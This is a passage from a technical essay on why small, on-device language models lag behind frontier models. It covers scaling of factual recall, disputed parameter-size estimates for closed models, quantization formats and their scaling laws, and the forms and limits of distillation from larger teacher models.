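Li then added release dates to the regression. If the densing law applied to facts, a model of fixed size should gain about 15 points a year. In the first version, the estimated change was −0.1 points a month (95% interval −0.3 to +0.1). In the revised version, which covered 100 models released up to June 2026, it was +0.13 points a month (−0.04 to +0.33). Even at the upper end of that interval, the size needed for a given level of recall would fall only 1.8-fold a year, compared with 11-fold under the densing law.

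Li ran similar regressions on other benchmarks, using scores that the developers had published:

| Test | Models | Gain per year at fixed size, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 30 | 24 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 10 |
| MMLU | 30 | 7 |
| Li's questions | 93 | 1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.4 |

Models of a given size have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. Longer reasoning helps little with factual recall. In 30 pairs, each comparing a model with and without longer reasoning, it raised scores by 2.3 points on average and did not raise them on the most obscure questions.

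This changes the forecast for GPT-4's level. GPT-4 answers 68.6% of Li's questions. The revised fit predicts that a model with 1.4 billion parameters would answer about 27%, and that matching GPT-4 would take around 620 billion. At 4 bits each, those parameters would fill ten top gaming graphics cards. The fit is uncertain by a factor of three, so 190 billion might be enough. That is still far too many for one card, but a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory could hold them.

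The flat trend may partly reflect how developers train small models, not only a hard limit. *Cram Less to Fit More* (2026) removed some of the facts from a Wikipedia-based training set so that it would not contain more than a model with 110 million parameters could store. The model memorized 1.3 times as many facts as it did with ordinary training, and matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full set. The larger model evidently used its extra capacity inefficiently. Careful selection of training data could therefore improve recall at a given size, until the model reaches its capacity.

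### The replication and the size of GPT-5.5

Li's first version also used the fit in reverse to estimate the sizes of closed models from their factual knowledge. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread quickly online. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and supported one of Li's two main results but not the other.

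The flat trend held when they controlled for developer and model family, left out the reasoning variants, and dropped the open-weight models that had set the tiers. They disagree with Li only about what the trend means. Li presents it as falsifying the densing law, but the law was never meant to cover recall of obscure facts, so the trend and the law can both be true.

The estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters after two corrections. One restored negative scores. Li subtracted a point for every wrong answer, and under the paper's stated method a tier's score could go below zero, but the code replaced negative scores with zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess a lot. With negative scores restored, the average for models under 1 billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while the average for models over 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. The line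 relating score to size became almost twice as steep, so GPT-5.5's lead over open-weight models implied far fewer additional parameters. The other correction removed 131 ambiguous or wrong questions, most of them about researchers who share a name with someone else in the field.

Benjamin and Lawrence do not believe the 1.5 trillion figure either, and take the large change as evidence that the method is unreliable. Li, replying as bojieli, agreed and said an AI agent had produced the paper and code in about four days. Li's estimates ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion depending on the scoring rule and the set of models. The revised paper no longer penalizes wrong answers and estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

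The revised method seems to underestimate closed models. It gives 2.0 trillion parameters for Grok 4, which has 3 trillion according to Musk. It puts GPT-4 at about 0.6 trillion, a third of the leaked figure. It gives 0.24 trillion for Claude Opus 4.8, although Truell's remark suggests about 1.5 trillion. Li explains that recent Opus models often decline to answer when unsure, which lowers their scores, and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

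### Why recall depends on total parameters

Estimates based on factual knowledge concern a model's total size, whereas estimates from speed and price mostly reflect active parameters. Among the mixture-of-experts models in Li's revised data, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that this difference is partly an artifact of the narrow range of active parameters, which is between 10 and 40 billion for most of these models. But they confirm that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones recalls facts like a dense model with 600 billion parameters, not one with 37 billion.

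*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Suppose a model has to memorize a yes-or-no label for each of n random inputs. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of labels, so any model needs roughly n parameters to represent all of them, and a dense model uses all its parameters for every input. In a mixture of experts, the router can divide the inputs among K experts, each of which memorizes only n/K labels. The total stays at about n parameters, but the model uses only one expert per input. With a billion inputs of dimension 1,000, the best division uses about 1,000 experts and roughly a million active parameters, a thousandth of what a dense model needs.

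Reasoning can't be divided among experts this way, because the model has to combine many pieces of information at once. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a one-layer model below a certain width can't tell whether two points in a network are connected through a third, however many experts it has. In their experiments, adding experts helped models memorize a phone book but not find shortest paths. When both were trained on 65 billion tokens of real text, a mixture of experts matched a dense model of the same total size on factual questions but did worse on mathematics. On a laptop, mixture-of-experts models therefore save computation but not the memory needed to store facts.

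### Looking facts up instead of storing them

A model with a search tool doesn't need to remember everything. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that models do substantially better on the benchmark's web search tasks than on questions they have to answer from memory. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much search helps. Li also cites 2023 work by Mallen and colleagues, which found that models are unreliable at recalling less popular facts and that retrieval helps them answer questions they get wrong from memory. These are the facts that small models lack most. A laptop can also keep an encyclopedia on its drive for the model to search offline, without using the memory the model needs.

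To benefit from search, a model has to recognize when it lacks the answer. This ability seems to be largely separate from how much factual knowledge the model has. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions that penalizes wrong guesses. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Grok 4 gave the most correct answers, which it linked to the model's large size. But Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest tier, was the least likely to guess when it lacked the answer, doing so 28% of the time, less than a third as often as GPT-5. Haiku is not an on-device model, but the result suggests that a model doesn't have to be large to recognize when it should search.

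Search also has drawbacks. Each lookup takes time and adds text for the model to read, and a web search sends the query to someone else's server, which defeats part of the purpose of running a model locally.

Knowledge that users don't ask for directly is also harder to replace. For example, a programmer may ask for help with an error caused by a known bug in an obscure library. A model that has stored knowledge of the bug can mention it right away, while one that hasn't may never search for it. *AA-Omniscience* gives an example of a chat application where models with little stored knowledge gave worse results. Most factual benchmarks ask for the fact outright, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

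## Quantization and what fits in consumer memory

Most models work almost as well when quantized from the usual 16 bits per parameter to 4. A laptop can therefore run a model about four times as large as it could otherwise hold.

### How quantization works

A quantization program splits the model's parameters into small groups. For each group it stores a scale, divides every parameter by that scale, and rounds the result to one of a few allowed levels. When the model runs, the software multiplies each level by its group's scale, which roughly restores the original number.

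Four bits can encode 16 levels. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format that uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7. This format sets the scale to the largest absolute value in the group divided by 7. In the group below, the parameter with the largest absolute value is −0.70, so the scale is 0.1.

| Original parameter | Divided by 0.1 | Rounded | Restored | Restored from MXFP4 |
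|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| −0.13 | −1.3 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.125 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.0625 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.70 | −0.75 |

The scale takes up space too, so groups in practice have more than four parameters. With 64 parameters per group and a 16-bit scale, each parameter takes 4 + 16/64 = 4.25 bits.

One unusually large parameter can make the rest of its group less accurate. If the last parameter were −2.10, the scale would be 0.3, and −0.13 and 0.07 would both round to zero. In smaller groups, a large parameter affects fewer others, but smaller groups need more scales.

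The last column shows the same group in MXFP4, a 4-bit format that recent Nvidia and AMD chips can multiply directly. According to *CertiSum* (2026), its levels are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, and 32 parameters share a scale that must be a power of two (here 1/8). The levels are closest together near zero, so MXFP4 restores the two small parameters more accurately than the integer format does, and the two large ones less accurately. It uses 4.25 bits per parameter. *MXCode* (2026) explains that Nvidia's own variant, NVFP4, uses groups of 16 and finer scales, which brings the total to 4.5 bits.

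### Quantizing a finished model

Quantizing a model after training takes little compute. The simplest method rounds each parameter to the nearest level. The method in *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) is instead designed to keep each layer's output accurate, because errors in different parameters can cancel out in that output.

For example, a layer might multiply two inputs that are always equal by 0.44 and 0.14, then add the results. Because the inputs are equal, only the sum of the two parameters, 0.58, affects the output. If the quantization levels are 0.1 apart, plain rounding gives 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5. GPTQ rounds 0.44 to 0.4 and adds the missing 0.04 to the next parameter, which becomes 0.18 and rounds to 0.2. The total is now 0.6, so the error is 0.02 instead of 0.08. Real inputs are only partly correlated, so GPTQ runs 128 passages of web text through the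 model to measure how the inputs vary together, and uses the result to adjust the parameters it hasn't yet rounded.

Frantar's team tested this on OPT, a family of open-weight models. The table gives perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| OPT model | 16 bits | 4 bits, plain rounding | 4 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, plain rounding | 3 bits, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
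| 125 million | 27.65 | 37.28 | 31.12 | 1,300 | 53.85 |
| 6.7 billion | 10.86 | 12.10 | 11.39 | 5,800 | 14.86 |
| 13 billion | 10.13 | 11.32 | 10.31 | 3,400 | 11.61 |
| 175 billion | 8.34 | 10.54 | 8.37 | 7,300 | 8.68 |

Plain rounding to 4 bits made the largest model worse than the unquantized 13-billion-parameter model. With GPTQ, the largest model lost almost no quality, and quantizing it took about four hours on one data-center GPU. Larger models generally lost less, so quantization tends to do the most harm to models small enough to run on phones.

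### Training a model to tolerate rounding

Quantization-aware training lets the model adjust to the rounding. The training program keeps a precise copy of every parameter but makes each prediction with the rounded versions. It works out how the rounded parameters should change and applies those changes to the precise copy, as if there were no rounding. Small changes add up in the precise copy until a parameter rounds to a different level. After training, the developer can discard the precise copy.

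DeepSeek trained the experts in its V4 models this way, in MXFP4, after initial training, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss models also come in MXFP4. Hugging Face points out that a laptop then runs the same parameters the benchmarks tested, with essentially no further loss.

### Memory and speed on a laptop

Two formulas cover most of what a given machine can run:

memory for the parameters = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

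tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Multiplying the number of parameters by the bits per parameter gives 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. In practice the 4-bit version takes about 40 gigabytes, because it also stores scaling factors for the weights and keeps some layers at more than 4 bits.

Memory bandwidth also limits speed, because the chip must read the parameters again for every token. Apple's M4 Max laptop chip reads 546 gigabytes a second. A dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 40 gigabytes, so it can't exceed about 14 tokens a second, however fast the chip can calculate. Hugging Face reports 8 to 12 tokens a second.

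A mixture-of-experts model largely avoids this limit because the chip reads only the active parameters. The table compares three models on one laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Memory | Read per token | Upper limit, tokens per second | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 70 billion parameters, 4 bits | 40 GB | 40 GB | 14 | 8–12 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 5.1 billion active | 63 GB | about 2.7 GB | about 200 | 40–60 |
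| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 13 billion active, mixed precision | 87 GB | 4–14 GB | 40–140 | – |

gpt-oss-120b takes up more memory than the dense model but runs about five times as fast. It falls well short of its limit, probably because other work takes up more of the time once reading the parameters is this quick. This trade suits laptops like the MacBook Pro, which have a lot of memory but much less bandwidth than a data-center GPU. It suits a gaming card less well, because the card's 32 gigabytes are the tighter constraint.

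Quantization also speeds up a laptop more than a busy data center. A laptop nearly always has one user, while a data center can read the parameters once and use them for many users' next tokens, so reading takes up less of its total time. Maskey and colleagues found that on a data-center GPU, 4-bit parameters made a typical multiplication 3.7 times as fast for a single user but no faster with 256 requests at once.

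The model's intermediate results take up more memory with every token in the conversation. Hugging Face reports that generation on recent MacBooks slows by 30 to 50% past about 10,000 tokens.

### How DeepSeek V4 Flash fits on a laptop

At 16 bits, V4 Flash's 284 billion parameters would take 568 gigabytes. The programmer antirez made a version that fits in 128. andreaborio, in *DeepSeek V4 Flash DS4 GGUF*, gives its exact size as 86.7 gigabytes, or an average of 2.4 bits per parameter. (The figure of 80.8 gigabytes that often appears counts in units of 1,024³ bytes and would imply 2.3 bits.)

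The average is this low because of mixed precision, which stores different parts of the model at different numbers of bits. V4 Flash has 256 experts in each layer and uses six of them per token, along with one shared expert that is always active, according to Atomic Chat's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-GGUF*. The 256 experts contain most of the parameters, and antirez stored them at about 2 bits. The attention layers, the shared expert and the output layer affect every token but take up little space, so they keep 8 bits.

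Two bits is close to the lowest precision at which experts remain usable. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) found that experts at a uniform 3 bits performed almost as well as the originals, while a uniform 2 bits made them much worse. Below 2 bits per expert, the compressed model was smaller than a comparable dense model but less capable, so the dense model was the better choice. V4 Flash may lose less performance at 2 bits because it is larger and DeepSeek trained it for 4 bits. Its published scores usually come from the full version, so they slightly overstate the laptop version's ability.

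DeepSeek's own release is also less than seven times as large as antirez's version. A lossless file of V4 Flash's July update, which keeps the experts at their original 4 bits, takes 162 gigabytes (*DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF*), so going down to about 2 bits reduced the size by a factor of 1.9.

A laptop can run a model larger than its memory by keeping part of the model on its drive. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a mixture of experts in the 750-billion-parameter class, on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory. The layers that every token needs take 6.9 gibibytes and stay in memory. Each expert is stored as a separate record of about 12 to 20 megabytes, which the program can load when the router picks it. Drives are much slower than memory, so running a model this way is slower than holding it all in memory.

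### Does more training make a model harder to quantize?

On-device models are usually heavily overtrained, so it would be bad news for them if long training made rounding more harmful. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, concluded that it does. They trained 465 models, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters and up to 26 billion tokens, and quantized them afterward. The loss added by quantization followed this formula:

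added loss = C × (D^γ_D / N^γ_N) × e^(−P/γ_P)

D is the number of training tokens and N the number of parameters, as in Chinchilla's law, and P is the number of bits per parameter after quantization. The other symbols are fitted constants. Since γ_D and γ_N were similar, the added loss depended mainly on tokens per parameter, and it rose exponentially as the number of bits fell. Past a certain point, more training made the quantized model worse.

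Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that this result came mostly from the learning-rate schedule, which had also misled Kaplan and colleagues about model size. They quantized hundreds of intermediate versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the quantization error stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens and jumped only when the learning rate fell at the end of training. They also trained models with 160 million parameters on about 12 to 100 billion tokens, and all ended with similar quantization errors.

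This evidence is more relevant to real products than the 2024 law because it comes from much larger models. In a rerun of the earlier experiment with a 70-million-parameter model, however, the error still grew with more data, though more slowly.

Quantization-aware training has its own scaling law. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, ran 268 experiments at 4 bits, with 74 to 595 million parameters and 10 to 100 billion tokens. When they rounded both the parameters and the intermediate results, the added loss fell by 34% from the smallest model to the largest and rose by 22% from the least data to the most. With only the parameters rounded, which is more common on consumer hardware, it fell by 51% and rose by 43%. Their formula is:

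added loss = k × D^γ_D × (log₂ G)^γ_G / N^γ_N

G is the number of parameters in a group. With the fitted constants for rounding only the parameters, 4-bit quantization would raise the loss of a model with 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion training tokens and groups of 128 by about 0.019. Shrinking the unquantized model by about a fifth, to 6.3 billion parameters, would raise it by the same amount, while 4-bit quantization saves almost three-quarters of the memory. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the increase in loss would have to be several times larger to outweigh the memory savings.

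In *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, Dremov, Grangier and colleagues (2026) object that under this formula the added loss grows without limit as the data increases, so more training must eventually harm the model. In the 8-billion example, this would happen only at about 800 trillion tokens, so the objection matters little in practice for a model of that size.

Dremov's team at Apple ran 757 experiments that followed ordinary training with quantization-aware training. Earlier work had suggested using 10% of the training for the second phase, but the team found that the best share grows with the amount of training per byte of model. For a 1-bit model, choosing the right share could halve the training needed to reach the same loss. Larger models also tolerated fewer bits, and for a fixed amount of memory, the best choice shifted toward a larger model with fewer bits as training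 compute grew.

### Which abilities suffer first

Quantization can damage particular abilities in ways that average loss doesn't show. In *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested 293 configurations of GPTQ on Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. They grouped 14 benchmarks by whether they test recalling facts, applying knowledge or reasoning in several steps, and fitted a separate scaling law to each group.

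Reasoning was the most sensitive to the number of bits. By the study's fit, a Qwen3 model that scores 60% at 4 bits, after correcting for lucky guesses, would drop at 3 bits to about 53% on recall or application and to 50% on reasoning. A plausible explanation is that small errors build up over the steps of an argument. Llama 3 showed the same order of sensitivity, but a much smaller difference between reasoning and recall.

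At 2 bits, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters failed at every task tested. Those with at least 4 billion could still recall and apply knowledge if the quantization groups were small and GPTQ had enough sample text, but no setting restored their reasoning. Small models have improved most at reasoning, so quantizing them too far after training risks losing their biggest gains. The tests covered only dense models and one quantization method, so they provide little evidence about models trained for low precision.

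### Models near 1 bit

Maskey and colleagues asked how best to use a fixed amount of memory. They trained three models, each with about 7.8 gigabytes of parameters, and used quantization-aware training for the two low-bit models. They chose the quantization levels by clustering the parameter values instead of spacing the levels evenly.

| | 4 billion, 16 bits | 12 billion, 4 bits | 31 billion, 1 bit |
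|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 33.2% | 50.9% | 51.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 9.9% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.9% | 48.5% | 45.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 15.2% | 18.3% |
| Tokens per second | 89 | 79 | 61 |

Both low-bit models beat the 16-bit one on all 12 benchmarks. But most of the gain came from the step to 4 bits, and the further step to 1 bit gave mixed results and slowed generation. The comparison holds memory constant but not training compute. All three models were trained on the same 150 billion tokens, so the largest took almost eight times as much compute to train as the smallest. But the largest model saw fewer than five tokens per parameter, and its lead might have grown with more data.

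Models labeled "1-bit" can use more than 1 bit per parameter. Maskey's version takes 1.25 bits when the scales are included. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) notes that many methods for quantizing finished models to 1 bit use 2 to 4 bits per parameter once everything is counted, while training a true 1-bit model is expensive. Models can also be compressed below 1 bit. In *ShamAN-Q*, Mei, Kim and colleagues (2026) compressed a finished 0.6-billion-parameter model to about 0.8 bits per parameter, and it did as well as an earlier method at 1.0. Their method breaks each layer's table of parameters into factors that take less space than one bit per entry.

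### A saving that developers can make only once

Going from 16 bits to 1 shrinks a model by a factor of 16 at most, and a developer can do it only once. The gain in capability is smaller still, because each parameter does less at low precision. Maskey and colleagues estimate that a parameter with P bits is worth 1 − e^(−P/3.32) of a full-precision one. This gives the following values for one gigabyte of memory:

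| Bits per parameter, with scales | Parameters per gigabyte | Value of each | Full-precision equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 billion | 99% | 0.5 billion |
| 4.25 | 1.9 billion | 72% | 1.4 billion |
| 1.25 | 6.4 billion | 31% | 2.0 billion |

By this estimate, 4-bit models get 2.7 times as much out of each gigabyte as 16-bit ones, and 1-bit models get about 4 times as much. The factor would never exceed 4.9, however few bits were used. The formula comes from models with up to 3.9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better at low precision.

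The limit is firmer for facts, since one bit of memory can't hold more than one bit of information. A model that has filled its capacity of about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter must lose facts if it is stored in fewer bits than that, so it can shrink at most four- to eightfold from 16 bits without losing any.

Under the densing law, the size needed for a given score halves every 3.5 months, so the fourfold gain from 16 bits to 1 is worth about seven months of progress. Most of that gain is already in use, because 4-bit versions were standard for local models by mid-2024. Going from 4 bits to 1 would add another factor of 1.5, or about two months. If the law overstates the pace by a factor of two, that step would be worth about four months.

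Quantization can therefore shorten the lag of on-device models, but only until the number of bits per weight can't be reduced further. After that, a better model for the same laptop has to come from better training, and a larger model needs more memory. The top MacBook Pro had 128 gigabytes of memory at the end of 2023 and still had 128 in the spring of 2026.

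## Distillation from large models into small ones

Much of the training that improves small models is now distillation, in which a larger model (the teacher) is used to train the small one (the student). The teacher has to exist first, so distillation also affects how far small models lag behind the frontier.

### The main forms of distillation

In ordinary training, the target at each position is the token that came next in the text. In the original form of distillation, the target is the teacher's whole list of probabilities. After the words "The capital of Australia is", ordinary training treats "Canberra" as 100% right and everything else as equally wrong. A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 9% and Melbourne 1%. A student that gives Sydney 10% and Melbourne 30% then learns that its figure for Melbourne is far too high and its figure for Sydney about right. The loss is:

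distillation loss = −τ² × Σ p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The temperature, τ, controls how much the less likely tokens count. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores, and dividing those scores by a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's figures become about 70%, 22% and 7%. The factor τ² keeps the adjustments to the student about the same size at any temperature. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got the best students at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. They suspect that earlier studies favored other temperatures because they trained on the same data repeatedly.

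A simpler method is to have the teacher write text and train the student on it like any other text. Each token carries less information this way, but the developer needs only the teacher's answers. This matters for closed models, whose providers don't reveal the probabilities that the original form requires, as noted in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a weakness of both methods: the student trains on text it didn't write, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation therefore has the student write the answers and the teacher score them token by token. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that each token in effect earns a reward equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. If the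 student gave a token 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is log(0.05/0.5), or −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. The teacher doesn't have to supply probabilities for every possible token. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses only the 16 tokens to which the student gives the highest probabilities at each position.

The teacher can also give each of the student's answers a single overall grade, and the student learns from these grades by reinforcement learning. This also works when the teacher is a closed model.

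| Form | Who writes the text | What the student learns from | What the developer needs from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Usually people | Probabilities for each token | Probabilities |
| Training on the teacher's text | Teacher | The text | Answers |
| On-policy, scored by token | Student | Probabilities for each token | Probabilities |
| On-policy, graded as a whole | Student | One grade per answer | Answers |

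### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge's team, mostly at Apple, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They studied only the original form, with the student matching the teacher's probabilities on web text. Their law predicts the student's loss to within about 1%:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

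L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N_S is the student's size, D_S is the number of tokens it trains on, and L̃_S is the loss it would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of data. The remaining symbols are fitted constants. The last bracket resembles Chinchilla's law and shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's loss, so they don't appear separately.

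A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second, because its predictions are harder for the student to imitate. Beyond some point the second effect is larger, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues explain it with a simplified mathematical model in which teacher and student can each learn a limited set of patterns. A teacher with more capacity also learns patterns that the student can't represent, and puts less weight on the ones the student can. They saw the same effect in small networks trained on a puzzle with an easy rule and a hard one. Training the teacher on more data could also hurt the student, so the gap doesn't depend only on model size.

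*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) deals with a related problem in on-policy distillation. The teacher may suggest a good first step toward a solution that the student cannot finish. The proposed method therefore rewards the teacher's suggestions only if they raise the student's own chance of success.

Whether distillation beats ordinary training depends on which costs the developer has to count:

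| Costs besides training the student | Typical situation | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| None | The teacher exists and its probabilities are stored | Distillation, up to a compute threshold |
| Running the teacher | The teacher exists | Distillation, up to a compute threshold |
| Training the teacher | A new teacher whose stored probabilities can be reused | Ordinary training |
| Training and running the teacher | A new teacher for one student | Ordinary training |

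Running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. By the usual rules of thumb, training a student with 8 billion parameters takes 48 billion operations per token, while a 70-billion-parameter teacher takes 140 billion to produce its probabilities. With the same total compute, the developer could train the student without a teacher on almost four times as much text.

The threshold exists because distillation speeds up learning without changing what a model of a given size can represent. With enough data, ordinary training reaches the best result the student's size allows. A distilled student reaches the same result only if its teacher is ideally chosen, because otherwise the teacher's errors limit it. Larger students have a higher threshold, so with a large budget the smallest models gain the least from distillation.

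The law may be less discouraging than it sounds for on-device models, which developers overtrain heavily, because it describes loss on web text. Busbridge's team warn that their training data is poorly suited to studying reasoning. They also didn't test training on teacher-generated text, which is how DeepSeek produced the best-known distilled models.

### DeepSeek's R1 models

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the base model of V3, rewarding correct answers and use of a set format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. R1 went through further training stages, partly because R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages.

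DeepSeek then fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models (the "students"), with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on text produced with R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the Qwen students were trained on about 800,000 samples, less than a sixth of the number of answers R1-Zero generated. The students needed no reinforcement learning of their own. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the 32- and 70-billion-parameter students beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning. At 4 bits per parameter, the 32-billion-parameter student fits on a top gaming graphics card.

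DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to small models, and the distilled ones did better. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) made the same comparison with far less data, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on R1's answers to all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. Training on this small set could improve the model more than reinforcement learning from scratch, which usually takes much more data and compute. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes more generally that discovering how to reason takes a huge amount of compute, but a small model can learn the result through fine-tuning.

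### How developers train small models now

Several of the best-known families of small models were distilled from larger ones. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which Meta made by removing parts of larger Llama 3.1 models and then distilling, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which Google trained on a larger model's predictions. According to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), Google also used distillation for Gemma 3, both in pretraining and afterward, together with reinforcement learning. Google trained the 12-billion-parameter version on 12 trillion tokens, or 1,000 per parameter. It evidently considered distillation worthwhile even at that level of overtraining, which is far beyond the range of most of the Apple experiments.

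Alibaba distilled its smaller Qwen3 models from larger ones. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), which studied students of these models, notes that developers increasingly use on-policy distillation after pretraining. It also found that the student's answers become less varied, because the usual way of scoring the student penalizes it more for producing tokens the teacher gives a low probability than for leaving out tokens the teacher gives a high probability.

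Some small models, such as OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama, were pretrained without a teacher model, but other models in the same family may still depend on larger ones. Olmo 3's developers, for example, spent millions of GPU hours generating synthetic data.

Distillation probably doesn't help all abilities equally. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports a result that fits the pattern of small models improving quickly at reasoning but hardly at all at recalling facts. Distillation can teach a small model better ways to solve problems, but it doesn't increase the model's capacity to store facts.

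### What this means for the lag

Suppose a frontier model reaches a new score, and another developer needs three months to collect its answers and train a small model that matches it. Without those answers, the developer might have needed a year to find equally good methods. Distillation has then cut the lag from twelve months to three, but it can't eliminate the lag, because the developer can't start collecting answers until the frontier model exists.

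If small models improved only by distillation, and had the capacity to learn everything the teacher could do, their lag would depend on how long distillation takes and would stay about the same however fast the frontier moved. This is a good reason to expect a fairly constant lag, at least for reasoning.

The gap between the release dates of a large model and a small model distilled from it can be shorter than the time distillation takes, because a developer can start distilling before it releases the large model. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 and the smaller models distilled from it at the same time. Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-size Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of that lead to distillation from unreleased versions of Opus.

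Students can also surpass their teachers, partly because developers can discard the teacher's wrong answers, so the student learns from text that is better than the teacher's average. In *DecisionRank* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned from Gemma 4 31B to rank search results. On one benchmark, its score rose from 39.7 to 64.7, while the teacher scored 64.4. Beating a teacher at this narrow task is much easier than beating the best available model across a wide range of tasks.

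Reinforcement learning without a teacher is the more serious challenge to the argument. In March 2025, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a 32.5-billion-parameter model trained this way. *Compact Reasoning* reports that it outperformed R1, which is about 20 times as large, on some benchmarks. *DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B vs QwQ-32B* (2026) compares QwQ-32B with a model of the same size distilled from R1. The distilled model scores higher on two mathematics tests but lower on science questions and coding.

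DeepSeek's comparison doesn't show that small models need a teacher to reason well. Another team got similar results with reinforcement learning, though Alibaba hasn't disclosed the training data, which may include text from larger models. A small model can also serve as its own teacher through on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the student with extra information, such as the correct solution, provides the scores.

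Small models can improve through these methods without depending on the frontier, but they gain no advantage over it, because frontier developers can use the same methods on larger models. Those developers may also be able to test the methods cheaply on small models first, since *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a way to transfer a weaker model's gains from reinforcement learning to a stronger one. To overtake the frontier, small models would have to gain more from reinforcement learning than large models do, and QwQ-32B is not evidence that they do.

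### Disputes over distilling closed models

A developer who owns a frontier model can distill it freely, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that frontier companies routinely do so to make cheaper versions. Distillation by outsiders is disputed. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's requests included asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers for reinforcement learning. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so outsiders can start distilling a model almost as soon as it is available.

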